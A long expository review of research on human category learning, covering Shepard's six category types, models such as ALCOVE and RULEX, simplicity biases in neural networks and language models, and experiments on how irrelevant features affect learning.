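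Love, Medin and Gureckis, in *SUSTAIN*, describe another way to start simple without searching through rules. Their model begins with a simple grouping of the objects and adds a cluster only after a surprise, such as learning that a bat is a mammal and not a bird.

But the simple pattern doesn't always come first in gradual learning. In one of Kruschke's simulations, most objects followed a one-feature rule, but the two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other objects. ALCOVE learned the exceptions first, and the objects that followed the rule overtook them only after attention had shifted. RULEX would start with the one-feature rule whatever the frequencies.

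One-feature categories are also where ALCOVE's fit to people is most in doubt. Ashby and Ell (2002) examined its predictions for 140 combinations of settings and found that in almost all of them, it either learned one-feature categories too poorly or made the difference between simple and complex categories too small. This would be expected if people sometimes find one-feature rules by testing them directly rather than by gradually shifting their attention.

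### What networks find easy

ALCOVE was designed to resemble people. If general-purpose networks also learn simple categories first, the bias may not require any psychological mechanism.

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, trained 25 small networks on each of the 65,536 categories possible with four two-valued features. They measured learning effort by the average error throughout training and compared it with the length of each category's shortest formula. Since that length depends on the available connectives, they repeated the comparison for 358 logical languages. In every language, categories with longer formulas tended to take more effort to learn, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. It was much weaker in languages with a connective for "exclusive or" or its negation, because these connectives give short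 formulas to patterns like Type II that are hard for networks to learn.

The bias can exist before any training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that sort the 128 objects defined by seven two-valued features. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which category it computed each time. They measured a category's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a given category. The number of possible categories doubles with each extra bit, so the networks produced simple and complicated categories about equally often, whereas a category chosen at random would almost always be complicated.

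Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by using units whose output levels off for strong inputs and by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. At the widest range they tried, the simplest categories were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this was no longer enough to offset the huge number of complicated ones. They trained networks on 64 of the objects and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse than the others when the true category was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complicated. In networks with common ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, the range of starting weights made almost no difference.

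These results are stronger evidence for a bias toward compressible categories than for one toward few features. A category with one member out of 128 has a highly compressible list of answers, but a learner must know all seven features to recognise that member.

Experience can matter too. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) trained a network on problems that a language model had generated. The network's difficulties with Types I to VI then resembled people's, though it learned much faster than people did.

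Language models show a similar bias when they learn from examples in a prompt. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, invented a word, "bnik", and gave models ten examples of it and ten counterexamples. In one example, Alice might have 10 of 15 apples, which counts as having bnik of them. The model then had to judge a new case. The meanings ranged from one-operator definitions, such as "less than 5", to definitions with five operators. From the simplest meanings to the most complex, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 percent for Gemma 2 9B and from 90 to 74 percent for Qwen2 72B, the largest model tested. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was strong in all four models, but for the largest it narrowly missed statistical significance. Wang and colleagues used only one wording for the prompts.

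This is limited evidence for gradual learning, because a model's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so it isn't adjusting associations after each example as ALCOVE does. The model was also trained on a vast amount of text by people, and could have picked up the human preference for simple concepts from that. The meanings of "bnik" involved at most two quantities, the number of objects and how many of them someone has, so the experiment tested the length of definitions rather than the number of features.

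*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested a range of newer models on a task that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman had designed for people. The task was to learn invented adjectives for objects of three sizes, three colours and three shapes. An average of 22 people had seen each list of examples, so the models could be compared directly with humans. The study concluded that LLMs model how humans learn such rules.

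### The reply from rule theorists

Defenders of rules can accept nearly all of these findings. A person may struggle with the same categories as a network without learning the way the network does, since someone who tests short rules before long ones would also find those categories hard. Carcassi and Szymanik point out that the two accounts may be compatible. A theory of rules could describe what a learner works out, and a network could describe how the brain does it, just as a pocket calculator adds using only circuits. On that view, evidence for rules would usually support networks too. The exception would be evidence that people have a mental equivalent of "exclusive or", which would make some categories easy for people but hard for networks.

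A learner that changes gradually can still pick up general patterns first and improve suddenly, so sudden improvement does not prove that a learner is testing rules. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found that GPT-2 small, a small language model, acquired different linguistic behaviours abruptly, one after another, although training changes a network's weights in small steps. The model also showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words before behaviour specific to individual words.

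A better test is to ask people about objects unlike any they have seen. Kruschke describes experiments in which most objects followed a one-feature rule and a few were exceptions. Some test objects lay well outside the range of the training examples, and the training example nearest to them was an exception. A learner who relies only on similarity should treat these objects like the exception, but people usually followed the rule. According to Kruschke, models that only store examples can't reproduce this result, although Nosofsky and Johansen questioned how general it is. Kruschke and Michael Erickson's solution was ATRIUM, a model that combines a rule system with a memory for examples and learns which to rely on for each object.

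The evidence from fitting models is divided. Choi, in *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, found that ALCOVE fitted people's learning better than RULEX did, even in a task where they knew which features mattered and had to find the rule connecting them. But RULEX predicted how individual students would classify new rocketships better than ALCOVE did. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts from a Bayesian model that favours short rules and uses a network to bring its predictions closer to people's answers. One of its tests used the same task with invented adjectives, which covers 108 concepts. People did far better than chance but made many mistakes, which suggests that even if they reason about rules, something else also shapes their answers.

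## Does classification get harder as more features matter?

All four explanations predict that people will learn a one-feature category faster than one that depends on three features. Their predictions differ for the cases in between. Most of the evidence comes from studies of the six ways to split eight objects, known as Types I to VI.

In the original experiment, published by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins in 1961, people saw the eight objects one at a time, chose a category for each and learned whether they were right. They continued until they had classified all eight objects correctly four times in a row. People made the fewest mistakes on Type I, more on Type II, still more on Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on Type VI. Nosofsky and colleagues point out that only six people took part and that this order applies only to a person's first encounter with each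 type.

Type II was surprisingly easy to learn. Shepard and colleagues had a theory that people classify by similarity, so a classification should be hard to learn if it puts easily confused objects in different categories. They could test this by having people learn a different name for each object and recording which objects they confused. According to Pape and colleagues, the theory predicts the order I, IV, III, V, II, VI from easiest to hardest, but Type II was second easiest. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people had learned to ignore the irrelevant feature.

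### A larger replication

In 1994, Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students. Each student learned two of the six types, so 40 students learned each type. The objects were large or small squares and triangles, filled with solid or dotted lines. Students continued until they made four perfect passes in a row or completed 400 trials.

| Type | Relevant features | Mistakes in trials 17 to 32 | Average trials needed |
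|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2.5% | 44.0 |
| II | 2 | 15.6% | 85.4 |
| III | 3 | 28.6% | 121.6 |
| IV | 3 | 29.5% | 127.0 |
| V | 3 | 33.1% | 133.8 |
| VI | 3 | 34.1% | between 190 and 200 |

The classic order appeared again in both the students' first and second problems. Types III, IV and V did not differ significantly from one another, but every other step in the order was significant. Students ran out of trials in only six of the 240 attempts, four of them on Type VI.

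The last column includes the 32 error-free trials students needed to finish. Without these, Type I took about 12 trials, Type II about 53, Types III to V between 90 and 102, and Type VI roughly 160.

Type II's advantage over Type IV grew during learning. In the first 16 trials, students got 38 percent of Type II trials and 42 percent of Type IV trials wrong. By trials 65 to 80, they got 3 percent and 15 percent wrong. This fits the idea that people need some experience before they know which feature to ignore, but the advantage would also take time to appear if people tested one-feature rules before moving on to pairs.

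Nosofsky and colleagues also found that, in Type V, students made the most mistakes on the two exceptions to the shape rule. People who learn a rule and then its exceptions should show this pattern, but all the models the researchers tested also predicted it without using rules.

ALCOVE fit the learning curves best, ahead of both versions of the configural-cue model and John Anderson's rational model, which groups similar objects into clusters. ALCOVE accounted for 95.5 percent of the variance, and the rational model for 86.8 percent. The rational model learned Type I too slowly and, unlike people, learned Type III faster than Type II.

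This comparison favours models with selective attention over similar models without it, but it doesn't favour ALCOVE over a search through rules, because it included no rule-testing model. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, counts three published models that had successfully fitted the classic order by then: ALCOVE, RULEX (which tests rules) and SUSTAIN (which forms clusters).

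### Why Type II matters most

A learner who counts relevant features and one who looks for useful single features would disagree about how hard Type II is, because it has fewer relevant features than Types III to V but, unlike them, no feature that is useful alone. They would mostly agree about how hard the other types are.

| Explanation | Prediction for Type II |
|---|---|
| Few-feature hypotheses are few in number | Easier than Types III to VI |
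| Learners seek the shortest description | Easier than Type VI, but tied with Type III if only formula length counts |
| Limited learners test one feature at a time | Easier than Types III to V for people who go on to test pairs, but very hard for people who don't |
| Gradual learning without selective attention | Harder than Types III and IV |
| Gradual learning with selective attention | Easier than Types III to V once the learner ignores the irrelevant feature |

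The statistical prediction follows from the number of hypotheses in each group, with 6 that use exactly one feature, 30 that use two and 218 that use three. If a learner gives each group a third of the prior weight, a Type I rule starts out five times as probable as a Type II rule, and a Type II rule about seven times as probable as a rule of any other type. The learner should therefore find Type I easiest and Type II next, but Type VI should be no harder than Type III.

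If learners prefer short descriptions, the predicted order of difficulty depends on how they treat mistakes. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports that Goodman and colleagues' Rational Rules model, which favours short formulas, gives the classic order except at the setting that penalises a rule least for each example it gets wrong. At that setting, Type II becomes harder than Type III, probably because a tolerant learner can do fairly well on Type III with a rough one-feature rule, whereas no such rule helps with Type II. A neural network trained to have the same bias showed the same reversal.

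In RULEX, the lack of a useful single feature helps the learner on Type II. The learner soon gives up one-feature rules and can try pairs of features, one of which classifies every item correctly. In Types III to V, a rough one-feature rule may be good enough to keep, which leaves the learner with two exceptions to memorise.

### Colours reverse the order

If Type II is easy because people ignore the irrelevant feature, it should become hard when they can't ignore it. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this prediction in 1996 with 288 students, 48 for each type. The objects were eight colours, whose hue, brightness and saturation are integral features.

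The order from easiest to hardest was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, as the similarity theory predicts. Students made significantly more mistakes on Type II than on Types III and IV, but the difference between Types II and V was not significant.

Each object has three neighbours that differ from it in only one feature. The average number of these neighbours that belong to the same category as the object explains most of this order. The first row of the table gives this average.

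| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the same category | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty left by an average choice of features | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 3.00 |

Someone who classifies by overall similarity does best when an object's neighbours belong to its own category. They should therefore find Types III and IV easier than Types II and V, and Type VI hardest.

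The second row of the table uses Pape and colleagues' measure of remaining uncertainty, averaged over every possible choice of features, which gives the order for colours. The same measure gives the classic order when the learner always knows the most informative features. Which order appears may therefore depend on whether a learner can pick out the features that matter.

ALCOVE accounted for 94.2 percent of the variance in the mistakes with colours. It fitted best when its attention-learning rate was zero, so it explained the new order without the attention shifts it had used to explain the classic order. This strongly supports selective attention, especially since the reversal was predicted in advance.

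But the two experiments differed in other ways. Students who saw colours learned every type more slowly than students who saw shapes, and some of the colours were hard to tell apart. For example, the hues looked more alike in dull colours than in vivid ones. To check whether this had made Type II hard, Nosofsky and Palmeri looked separately at cases where hue, saturation or brightness was irrelevant. Type II was harder than Type IV in all three cases. They still warned against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison between experiments.

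A model can also learn Type II easily without shifting attention after each answer. *REFRESH* describes a similarity-based model with several fixed ways of comparing objects. Some require a close match on one feature and tolerate differences on the others, while some require a close match on two. A comparison that requires a close match on shape and colour but tolerates differences in size suits Type II. In both models, the advantage depends on treating features separately.

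### Instructions and materials

Type II can lose its advantage even when the features are separable. In 2013, Kurtz, Levering and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and reported a series of new experiments. According to Pape and colleagues, who include Kurtz, the results showed that Type II was no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged people to form rules or attend to particular features.

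The replication by Nosofsky and colleagues may have given such encouragement. Its instructions told students that "the relevant rule and dimensions" for the second problem had nothing to do with the first, which implied that there was a rule and that some features might not matter. But the exact effect of this wording is unclear because the experiment had no comparison group with different instructions.

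Kurtz had already found in 2005 that the choice of materials matters. In the first experiment, 109 students learned Type I, II or IV with patterned squares that differed in texture, border colour and whether they had a diagonal line. These features were separable but less obvious than colour (black or white) and shape (square or triangle). Students had at most 72 trials and could stop after getting 12 right in a row within a block.

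| Type | Average accuracy during learning | Students who reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| I | 95% | 97% |
| II | 71% | 44% |
| IV | 72% | 26% |

Students had the same average accuracy on Types II and IV. More students mastered Type II, but this difference was not statistically significant. A larger sample might well have confirmed it, because an earlier study by Bradley Love with the same kind of squares also found equal accuracy, but significantly more people reached 95 percent on Type II.

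The choice of measure therefore matters. Someone who hasn't worked out the Type II rule can only guess or remember individual objects, while someone who uses a single feature in Type IV is right three times out of four. But someone who finds the Type II rule can stop making mistakes. Average accuracy may hide this difference between the types, and counting the people who master each type may exaggerate it.

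Love's study also included a version in which people rated how pleasant the objects were and learned the categories only incidentally. Kurtz reports that in this version Type II was harder than Type IV and as hard as Type VI. People who aren't looking for a rule evidently have little reason to discover how two features that are useless on their own work together.

The classic order weakened online too. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports a February 2012 replication with 228 people, 38 for each type. Type I was easy, but Type II was close in difficulty to Types III to V, though at least slightly easier when judged by time to mastery. For most of the types, people took nearly twice as long as Nosofsky and colleagues' students, and many did not master the categories within 240 trials.

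Low motivation might explain this, so the researchers recruited 82 more people for Types II and IV. Some received $0.75, while others received $2 and could earn up to $2.50 more for correct answers. People signed up faster for the higher pay and fewer dropped out, but they learned no better, and Types II and IV remained about equally hard.

The online study used the same family of patterned squares as Love and Kurtz, so its results may be due more to the squares than to being run online. It is best seen as further evidence that materials matter. Researchers still test new models against the classic order. For example, *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning* applies a model to insects with thick or thin legs, thick or thin antennae, and one of two kinds of mouth.

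### Children and monkeys

In 2008, Minda, Desroches and Church tested children aged three, five and eight on Types I to IV. Pape and colleagues report that Type II was the hardest of the four. Older children did better than younger ones on Type III and worse on Type IV, but Pape and colleagues had only the average scores, so they couldn't test whether this pattern was reliable.

J. David Smith, J. Paul Minda and David Washburn trained four rhesus monkeys to classify objects with a joystick. The University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004) reports more than 300,000 trials in total. According to *Category learning in rhesus monkeys* (2004), monkeys and humans both found one-feature categories easiest and categories that required memorising each object hardest. But the monkeys, unlike the humans, had great difficulty with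 exclusive-or categories such as Type II.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that language makes Type II easy by letting people put a rule such as "black squares and white triangles" into words. Four monkeys are a small sample, and monkeys differ from people in many ways besides language. People also struggle with exclusive-or categories in some experiments. In *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman tested both species with three different numbers of features, and both kept making mistakes throughout.

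### Steady growth or faster?

The 1994 results can support either steady or accelerating growth in difficulty, depending on which three-feature categories are compared with Type II. The average number of trials rose by 41 from Type I to Type II and by 42 from Type II to the average of Types III, IV and V, which looks like steady growth. But from Type II to Type VI, it rose by between 105 and 115.

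Types I, II and VI better isolate the effect of the number of relevant features, because in each type all the relevant features are equally important, and without any one of them a learner can only guess. But because there are always three features in total, the number of irrelevant features falls from two to none as the number of relevant ones rises from one to three. If irrelevant features slow people down, this would hide some of the difficulty that each extra relevant feature adds.

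Learners also get less practice with each combination of relevant values when more features matter. In one pass through the eight objects, a Type I learner sees each value of the relevant feature four times, a Type II learner sees each combination of relevant values twice, and a Type VI learner sees each combination once. If learning depended only on how often people saw each combination, Type VI would take twice as long as Type II. Leaving out the final 32 trials, it took about three times as long, so the lack of repetition probably isn't the whole explanation.

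Other experiments add relevant features by adding categories. Also in 1961, the psychologists Walker and Bourne varied the amounts of relevant and irrelevant information and found that people made more mistakes as either increased. Trabasso and Bower explain in *Component learning* that the usual two-category problem has one relevant feature. Their four-category problem had two, and the same design with three would have eight categories.

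This creates a different confound, because a person guessing among eight categories is wrong more often than one guessing between two. Suppose someone makes an average of ten mistakes while learning one feature, has the same chance of working it out on every trial, and guesses at random until then. The table shows how many mistakes this person would make with more features, depending on whether they work on the features all at once or one at a time.

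| Relevant features | Categories | Mistakes, all at once | Mistakes, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | about 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | about 23 | 42.5 |

Each extra feature adds less learning time than the one before if people can work on all the features at once, and slightly more if they take them in turn. Trabasso and Bower's results fit working on all the features at once, because their students learned each feature about as fast as they would have learned it alone.

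As more features matter, mistakes increase slowly if the problem splits into separate one-feature problems and much faster if it doesn't, as in Types II and VI. But Types I, II and VI cover only one, two and three features, which is too few to tell whether difficulty doubles, triples or follows some other pattern with each added feature.

In a second experiment, Kurtz tested 171 students on squares that varied in five features rather than three. One group learned a category defined by one feature, and another learned an exclusive-or category defined by two. Two more groups learned family resemblance categories, in which an object belongs with whichever of two opposite prototypes it resembles more. For one of these groups, Kurtz left out the borderline objects, so every object shared at least four of its five values with its prototype.

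| Category | Average accuracy during learning | Students who reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 93% | 93% |
| Exclusive-or on two features | 73% | 50% |
| Family resemblance | 68% | 11% |
| Family resemblance without borderline objects | 81% | 31% |

Students were significantly more accurate on the last category, where all five features were informative, than on the exclusive-or category, where only two mattered. Kurtz took this as a serious problem for theories in which difficulty depends on how many features need attention.

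The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because students didn't need all five features to learn the last category. Each object had at most one untypical value, so if any two features pointed to the same prototype, the answer was certain, and if they disagreed, a third settled it. Two features were enough for eight of the 12 objects. A student who used only one feature would have been right 83 percent of the time, close to the average accuracy of 81 percent. Students in this group also saw each object twice as often, because there were half as many objects.

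Even so, the experiment shows that the number of informative features is a poor predictor of how hard a category is to learn. Extra features can make learning easier when they all indicate the same category, because a learner can miss some and still classify correctly. They make it harder when what each feature indicates depends on the others.

### Which accounts survive

The statistical argument is still a reason to prefer few features, but it doesn't explain how hard categories are to learn. It gives no reason why Type VI should take people so much longer than Type III, or why instructions should change where Type II ranks in difficulty. Its defenders can reply that people choose among different hypotheses when features are integral, because they don't perceive hue, brightness and saturation as separate. This explains the results with colours, but not those with patterned squares, whose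 features people can separate.

The shortest-description account handles Type VI better, because Type VI's shortest formula is very long, but it has the same trouble explaining the effects of instructions and materials. The description "black squares and white triangles" stays the same length when the learner is three years old or hasn't been told to look for a rule. The account therefore needs a theory of when people search for descriptions.

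Gradual learning can explain the order of difficulty only if it includes selective attention. A learner who only adds up single features would find Type II as hard as Type VI, but adults don't when the features are clearly separable. With attention, ALCOVE can explain both the classic order and the order for colours, whereas the first two accounts need further assumptions to do so. A low rate of attention learning might also explain the results from children and monkeys, but testing this would require fitting the model to their data.

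ALCOVE has difficulties too. After the students in Kurtz's first experiment had learned their categories, they rated how similar pairs of squares were. If learning shifts attention, as ALCOVE assumes, a match on a relevant feature should affect these ratings more than a match on an irrelevant one. This was true for Type I, but for Type II all three features had about the same influence, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.45. A match on both relevant features predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.62. Kurtz suggested that students had recoded the squares, perhaps by treating a combination of two features as a single property. That would make Type II close to a one-feature rule.

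Solving exclusive-or problems also looks more like finding a rule than gradually shifting attention. In Kurtz's second experiment, 80 percent of the students given the exclusive-or category ended up either above 90 percent accuracy or below 65 percent, with about as many in each group. Moreton and Pertsova list such a split between solvers and non-solvers among the signs of deliberate rule-seeking, along with sudden improvement and the ability to state the rule. Nosofsky and colleagues found no such split in individual students' error counts in 1994, but almost all of their students succeeded within the 400 trials allowed, so there were few non-solvers to find.

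A search that begins with one feature explains why instructions matter, why some people solve Type II completely while others barely improve, and why a rough rule can keep people from perfect accuracy on family resemblance categories. It doesn't explain the detailed order of difficulty for integral features, which follows similarity closely. Most plausibly, people can learn either by searching for a rule or by similarity, and a search is more likely when the features are clear and the instructions tell people to look for a rule. Type I was easiest with both shapes and colours, in the laboratory and online, and for monkeys as well as people, but every account predicts this, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

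## Do irrelevant features slow people down?

Objects in the six types have only three features, so a learner never has more than two to ignore. Everyday objects have far more. If people look for useful features one at a time, each irrelevant feature is another one to try and reject, so the search should take longer as irrelevant features are added. Yet small children easily learn words like "dog".

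Perhaps this is because few of a dog's features are irrelevant. Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) use dogs as an example of a category in which many features go together, such as four legs, a tail and barking, and only a few don't matter. So extra features might do harm in some categories but not in others.

### Three studies, three answers

Edgell and colleagues (1996), in *Irrelevant Information in Probabilistic Categorization*, found that irrelevant features hurt people's performance. Participants in this kind of experiment often play a doctor. Edgell, Neace and colleagues describe a typical version in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*. People see a patient's test results, shown as a shape of a certain colour and size, guess which of two diseases the patient has, and then learn the answer. Patients with the same results can have different diseases, so nobody can be right every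 time. After hundreds of trials, the researchers measure how strongly each feature influences people's answers.

In the 1996 experiments, people relied less on a relevant feature when an irrelevant one appeared with it. But a second relevant feature reduced their reliance even more, so Edgell and colleagues attributed the effect to the complexity of the task rather than to irrelevance. Relying less on one feature doesn't necessarily make people less accurate. Someone who pays less attention to shape because colour also helps may get just as many diagnoses right.

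Kruschke and Johansen (1998), in *An Attentionally-Based Connectionist Model of Overshadowing and Cue-Competition in Human Learning*, explain such effects by limited attention. They found that a feature's noticeability made little difference when the feature appeared alone but a large difference when it appeared beside an irrelevant one, as it should if the two compete for attention. Edgell and colleagues preferred the explanation that people misremember less noticeable features and so underrate them. If so, a more noticeable irrelevant feature should do no extra harm, and in 1996 they found no significant sign that it did. Kruschke and Johansen later found extra harm in an experiment with pairs of words, and argued that the 1996 test had not been sensitive enough to detect it.

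Minda and Smith (2001), in *Prototypes in Category Learning*, found no effect of extra features in family resemblance categories. People in their first experiment did learn better with more features, but the categories with fewer features were also less clearly structured. The advantage disappeared in a later experiment that removed this difference.

In 2006, Aaron Hoffman and Gregory Murphy found that having more features helped people learn categories. Their participants learned categories with either four or eight features, any three of which were enough for perfect accuracy. People with eight features reached perfect accuracy sooner and learned more of the features. Hoffman and Murphy suggested that people give more attention to a category when more of its features seem relevant. A simpler possibility is that people with eight features could skip the five they found hardest, while people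 with four could skip only one.

### Amoebas with sixteen legs

Earlier studies had found that adding features harmed learning when the features were useless, but not when they helped to predict the category. Vong and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the conflicting results by varying the number of features and the kind of category in one experiment. They recruited 886 people online to classify amoebas as "bivimias" or "lorifens". Each amoeba had 4, 10 or 16 legs, and each leg came in two forms. Each participant classified 100 amoebas and learned the correct answer after each one.

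One leg, chosen at random for each participant, predicted the category 90 percent of the time. For about a third of the participants, the other legs were irrelevant and matched the category half the time. For another third, the other legs predicted it 70 percent of the time. For the rest, every leg predicted it 90 percent of the time, which made a family resemblance category. Within each category, the computer chose the form of each leg independently, so every predictive leg added information.

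The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people lost as the number of legs increased. A negative number means they did slightly better.

| How often each of the other legs was right | From 4 to 10 legs | From 10 to 16 legs | From 4 to 16 legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| 70% | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 90% | 1 | −3 | −2 |

When only one leg mattered, the 12 extra legs lowered performance by about 15 points (95 percent interval, 7 to 22). When every leg was equally useful, they made no measurable difference, but the evidence for no effect was weak, with the data favouring it by only about 3 to 1. The legs may also have been so reliable that the task was already easy and extra ones couldn't help.

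Vong and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 888 people learned only family resemblance categories. Each leg indicated the correct category 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points with each 10-point drop in reliability, but the number of legs again made no difference, and this time the data favoured no effect by 18 to 1. In the groups with the least reliable legs, people were right only 63 percent of the time in the last 20 trials, so they had plenty of room to improve.

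The extra legs did no harm, but it is more surprising that they didn't help. If each leg is right 70 percent of the time, someone who goes with the majority of the legs, and guesses when they are tied, will be right 78 percent of the time with four legs, 90 percent with ten and 95 percent with 16. People were right 63 percent of the time, which is worse than the 70 percent they would have achieved by learning what a single leg indicated and ignoring the others.

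### Using every feature or one at a time

Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2016), in *Do additional features help or harm during category learning?*, compared models of how people learn this task, using data from 442 participants. One was naive Bayes, a statistical method that uses every feature and treats each as a separate piece of evidence. If x_i is the form of leg i and y is a category, then

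p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × p(x_1 | y) × p(x_2 | y) × … × p(x_D | y),

where D is the number of legs. The model chooses the category with the higher probability. In the 2019 version, it estimates each p(x_i | y) as (n_yi + 1)/(n_y + 2), where n_y is the number of examples of category y so far and n_yi is the number of those in which leg i had that form. If seven of the first eight lorifens had a curly front leg, the estimate for curly front legs in lorifens is 8/10.

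Suppose the model has learned that one leg is right 90 percent of the time and three others 70 percent of the time. It is then shown an amoeba whose best leg points to lorifen while the other three point to bivimia. The best leg favours lorifen by 9 to 1. Each of the others favours bivimia by 7 to 3, and together they favour it by (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1. The model therefore answers "bivimia", with a probability of 59 percent.

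The competing model tests hypotheses. It holds a single one-feature rule at a time, such as "curly front leg means lorifen", and unlike RULEX it never tries anything more complicated. It gives each rule h a score,

u(h) = (1 + correct answers with h) / (2 + trials with h),

and after discarding a rule, it picks the next one with probability u(h) divided by the sum of all the scores. A rule that was right on seven of nine trials has a score of 8/11, while an untried rule has a score of 1/2. In this version, from 2019, the model drops a rule after any mistake. In 2016, the model kept its rule with a probability equal to the score, and the score had 1 instead of 2 in the denominator, so untried rules started at 1.

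A simplified calculation shows why the intermediate condition matters most for choosing between the models. Suppose a learner drops its rule after each mistake and picks the next at random, ignoring the scores. A rule with accuracy a lasts an average of 1/(1 − a) trials, the last of which is a mistake. With four legs, only one of them relevant, there are eight possible rules. The right one lasts ten trials on average, its reverse lasts 1.1, and the other six last two each. Using each rule once therefore takes about 23 trials and produces eight mistakes, for an accuracy of 65 percent. The table compares this learner with one that already knows how reliable every leg is and combines the evidence from all of them.

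| How often each of the other legs is right | Learner | 4 legs | 10 legs | 16 legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Combines all legs | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | One rule at a time | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| 70% | Combines all legs | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 70% | One rule at a time | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| 90% | Combines all legs | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | One rule at a time | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the intermediate condition, extra legs help a learner who combines them, because each adds some evidence, but hurt a learner who tests one rule at a time, because they add more mediocre rules to get stuck on. People got worse with extra legs, as the one-rule-at-a-time model predicts. The other two conditions separate the models less clearly. When the extra legs are irrelevant, naive Bayes also gets slightly worse during learning, because learning that they are useless takes time. When the legs are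 equally good, naive Bayes has little room to improve.

In 2016, predicted accuracy typically differed from people's actual accuracy by 22.6 percentage points for naive Bayes, which was far too accurate, and by 3.3 points for the one-rule learner. But the one-rule learner stopped improving after the second block of 20 trials, while people continued to improve.

To capture this gradual improvement, Vong and colleagues built a hybrid. Like naive Bayes, it keeps an estimate of how well each leg predicts the category, but on each trial it attends to a single leg, f. It updates only the estimate for that leg, and decides using

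p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × p(x_f | y).

The model moves between legs much as the one-rule learner moves between rules. When it returns to a leg, it can use what it learned there before. Its error was 0.026, compared with 0.107 for a version that updated one leg per trial but used all of them to decide. People therefore seem to be limited both in how much they learn from each example and in how much of their knowledge they use for each decision.

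The 2019 paper left out that last version and found that the researchers could not use group averages to tell the hybrid from the one-rule learner. When they compared the models with each person's accuracy in the five blocks, the hybrid came closest for most people in most conditions. In the hardest conditions, many people's scores were closest to guessing.

These comparisons used only people's accuracy, not which leg each answer followed. Someone who used two legs at once, or all of them with a poor memory, might have a similar learning curve. Naive Bayes is also an extreme case of using every feature, because it forgets nothing and always chooses the more likely category. Vong and colleagues doubted that a less strict way of choosing would make it match people's accuracy, but its failure doesn't rule out every model that combines features.

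### How much of the loss was avoidable?

Irrelevant features should slow an efficient learner only slightly. The upper limit on the Winnow algorithm's mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of features. When only one feature is relevant, the limit rises from six mistakes with four features to ten with 16. But it assumes error-free labels, and even the best leg predicted the wrong label a tenth of the time.

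For the amoebas, imagine a learner who tracks how often every one-leg rule would have been right and follows the rule with the best record. On any trial, the right rule gains a point on a given irrelevant rule with probability 0.45 and loses one with probability 0.05. A standard bound then puts the probability that the irrelevant rule is level or ahead after m trials at no more than

(0.5 + 2√(0.45 × 0.05))^m = 0.8^m.

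With four legs, there are six irrelevant rules, and the probability that any of them has done as well as the right rule falls below 5 percent after 22 trials. With 16 legs, there are 30 irrelevant rules, and this takes 29 trials. The reverse of the right rule does so badly that it makes no practical difference. Guessing for seven more trials would lose people about three correct answers in 100, but they lost about 15. The examples contained enough information to avoid most of this loss, so that part came from how people searched or remembered.

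The comparison can't show whether human difficulty grows with the logarithm of the number of features, in direct proportion to it, or in some other way. The experiment measured people's accuracy over 100 trials, not how long they needed to find the right leg. Logarithmic growth would divide a 15-point loss into about 10 points from 4 to 10 legs and 5 from 10 to 16. The simplified one-rule learner, whose search time grows in proportion to the number of rules, loses about 8 points and then 3, because its accuracy can't fall much further once it is near 50 percent. People lost 11 and then 3, and the intervals are wide enough to fit either pattern. A better test would train people until they mastered the categories and vary the number of features more widely.

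The cause of the loss is also uncertain. Sixteen small legs may be hard to see clearly and remember, so some people may have struggled before they could properly test any rule.

### Why "dog" is easier to learn

When nearly every feature is a good clue, a child who attends to one at a time can start with almost any of them. This is Vong and colleagues' answer to the puzzle of everyday categories, and it depends on those categories having a family resemblance structure. Rosch and Mervis, who developed the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, regarded that structure as a major principle behind natural categories, but it has exceptions. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, found that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks form scattered, disorganised categories, so a beginner in geology can't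 rely on nearly every feature being a good clue.

The amoeba experiments may also overstate how much people lose by using only one feature. The amoebas' legs varied independently within each category, so combining them was especially useful. Real animals' features tend to occur together, so someone who has noticed that an animal barks learns little more from its tail. Vong and colleagues suggest that people may process few features because this works well in everyday life, and not only because their capacity is limited. The amoeba experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, since people would ignore the extra legs in either case.

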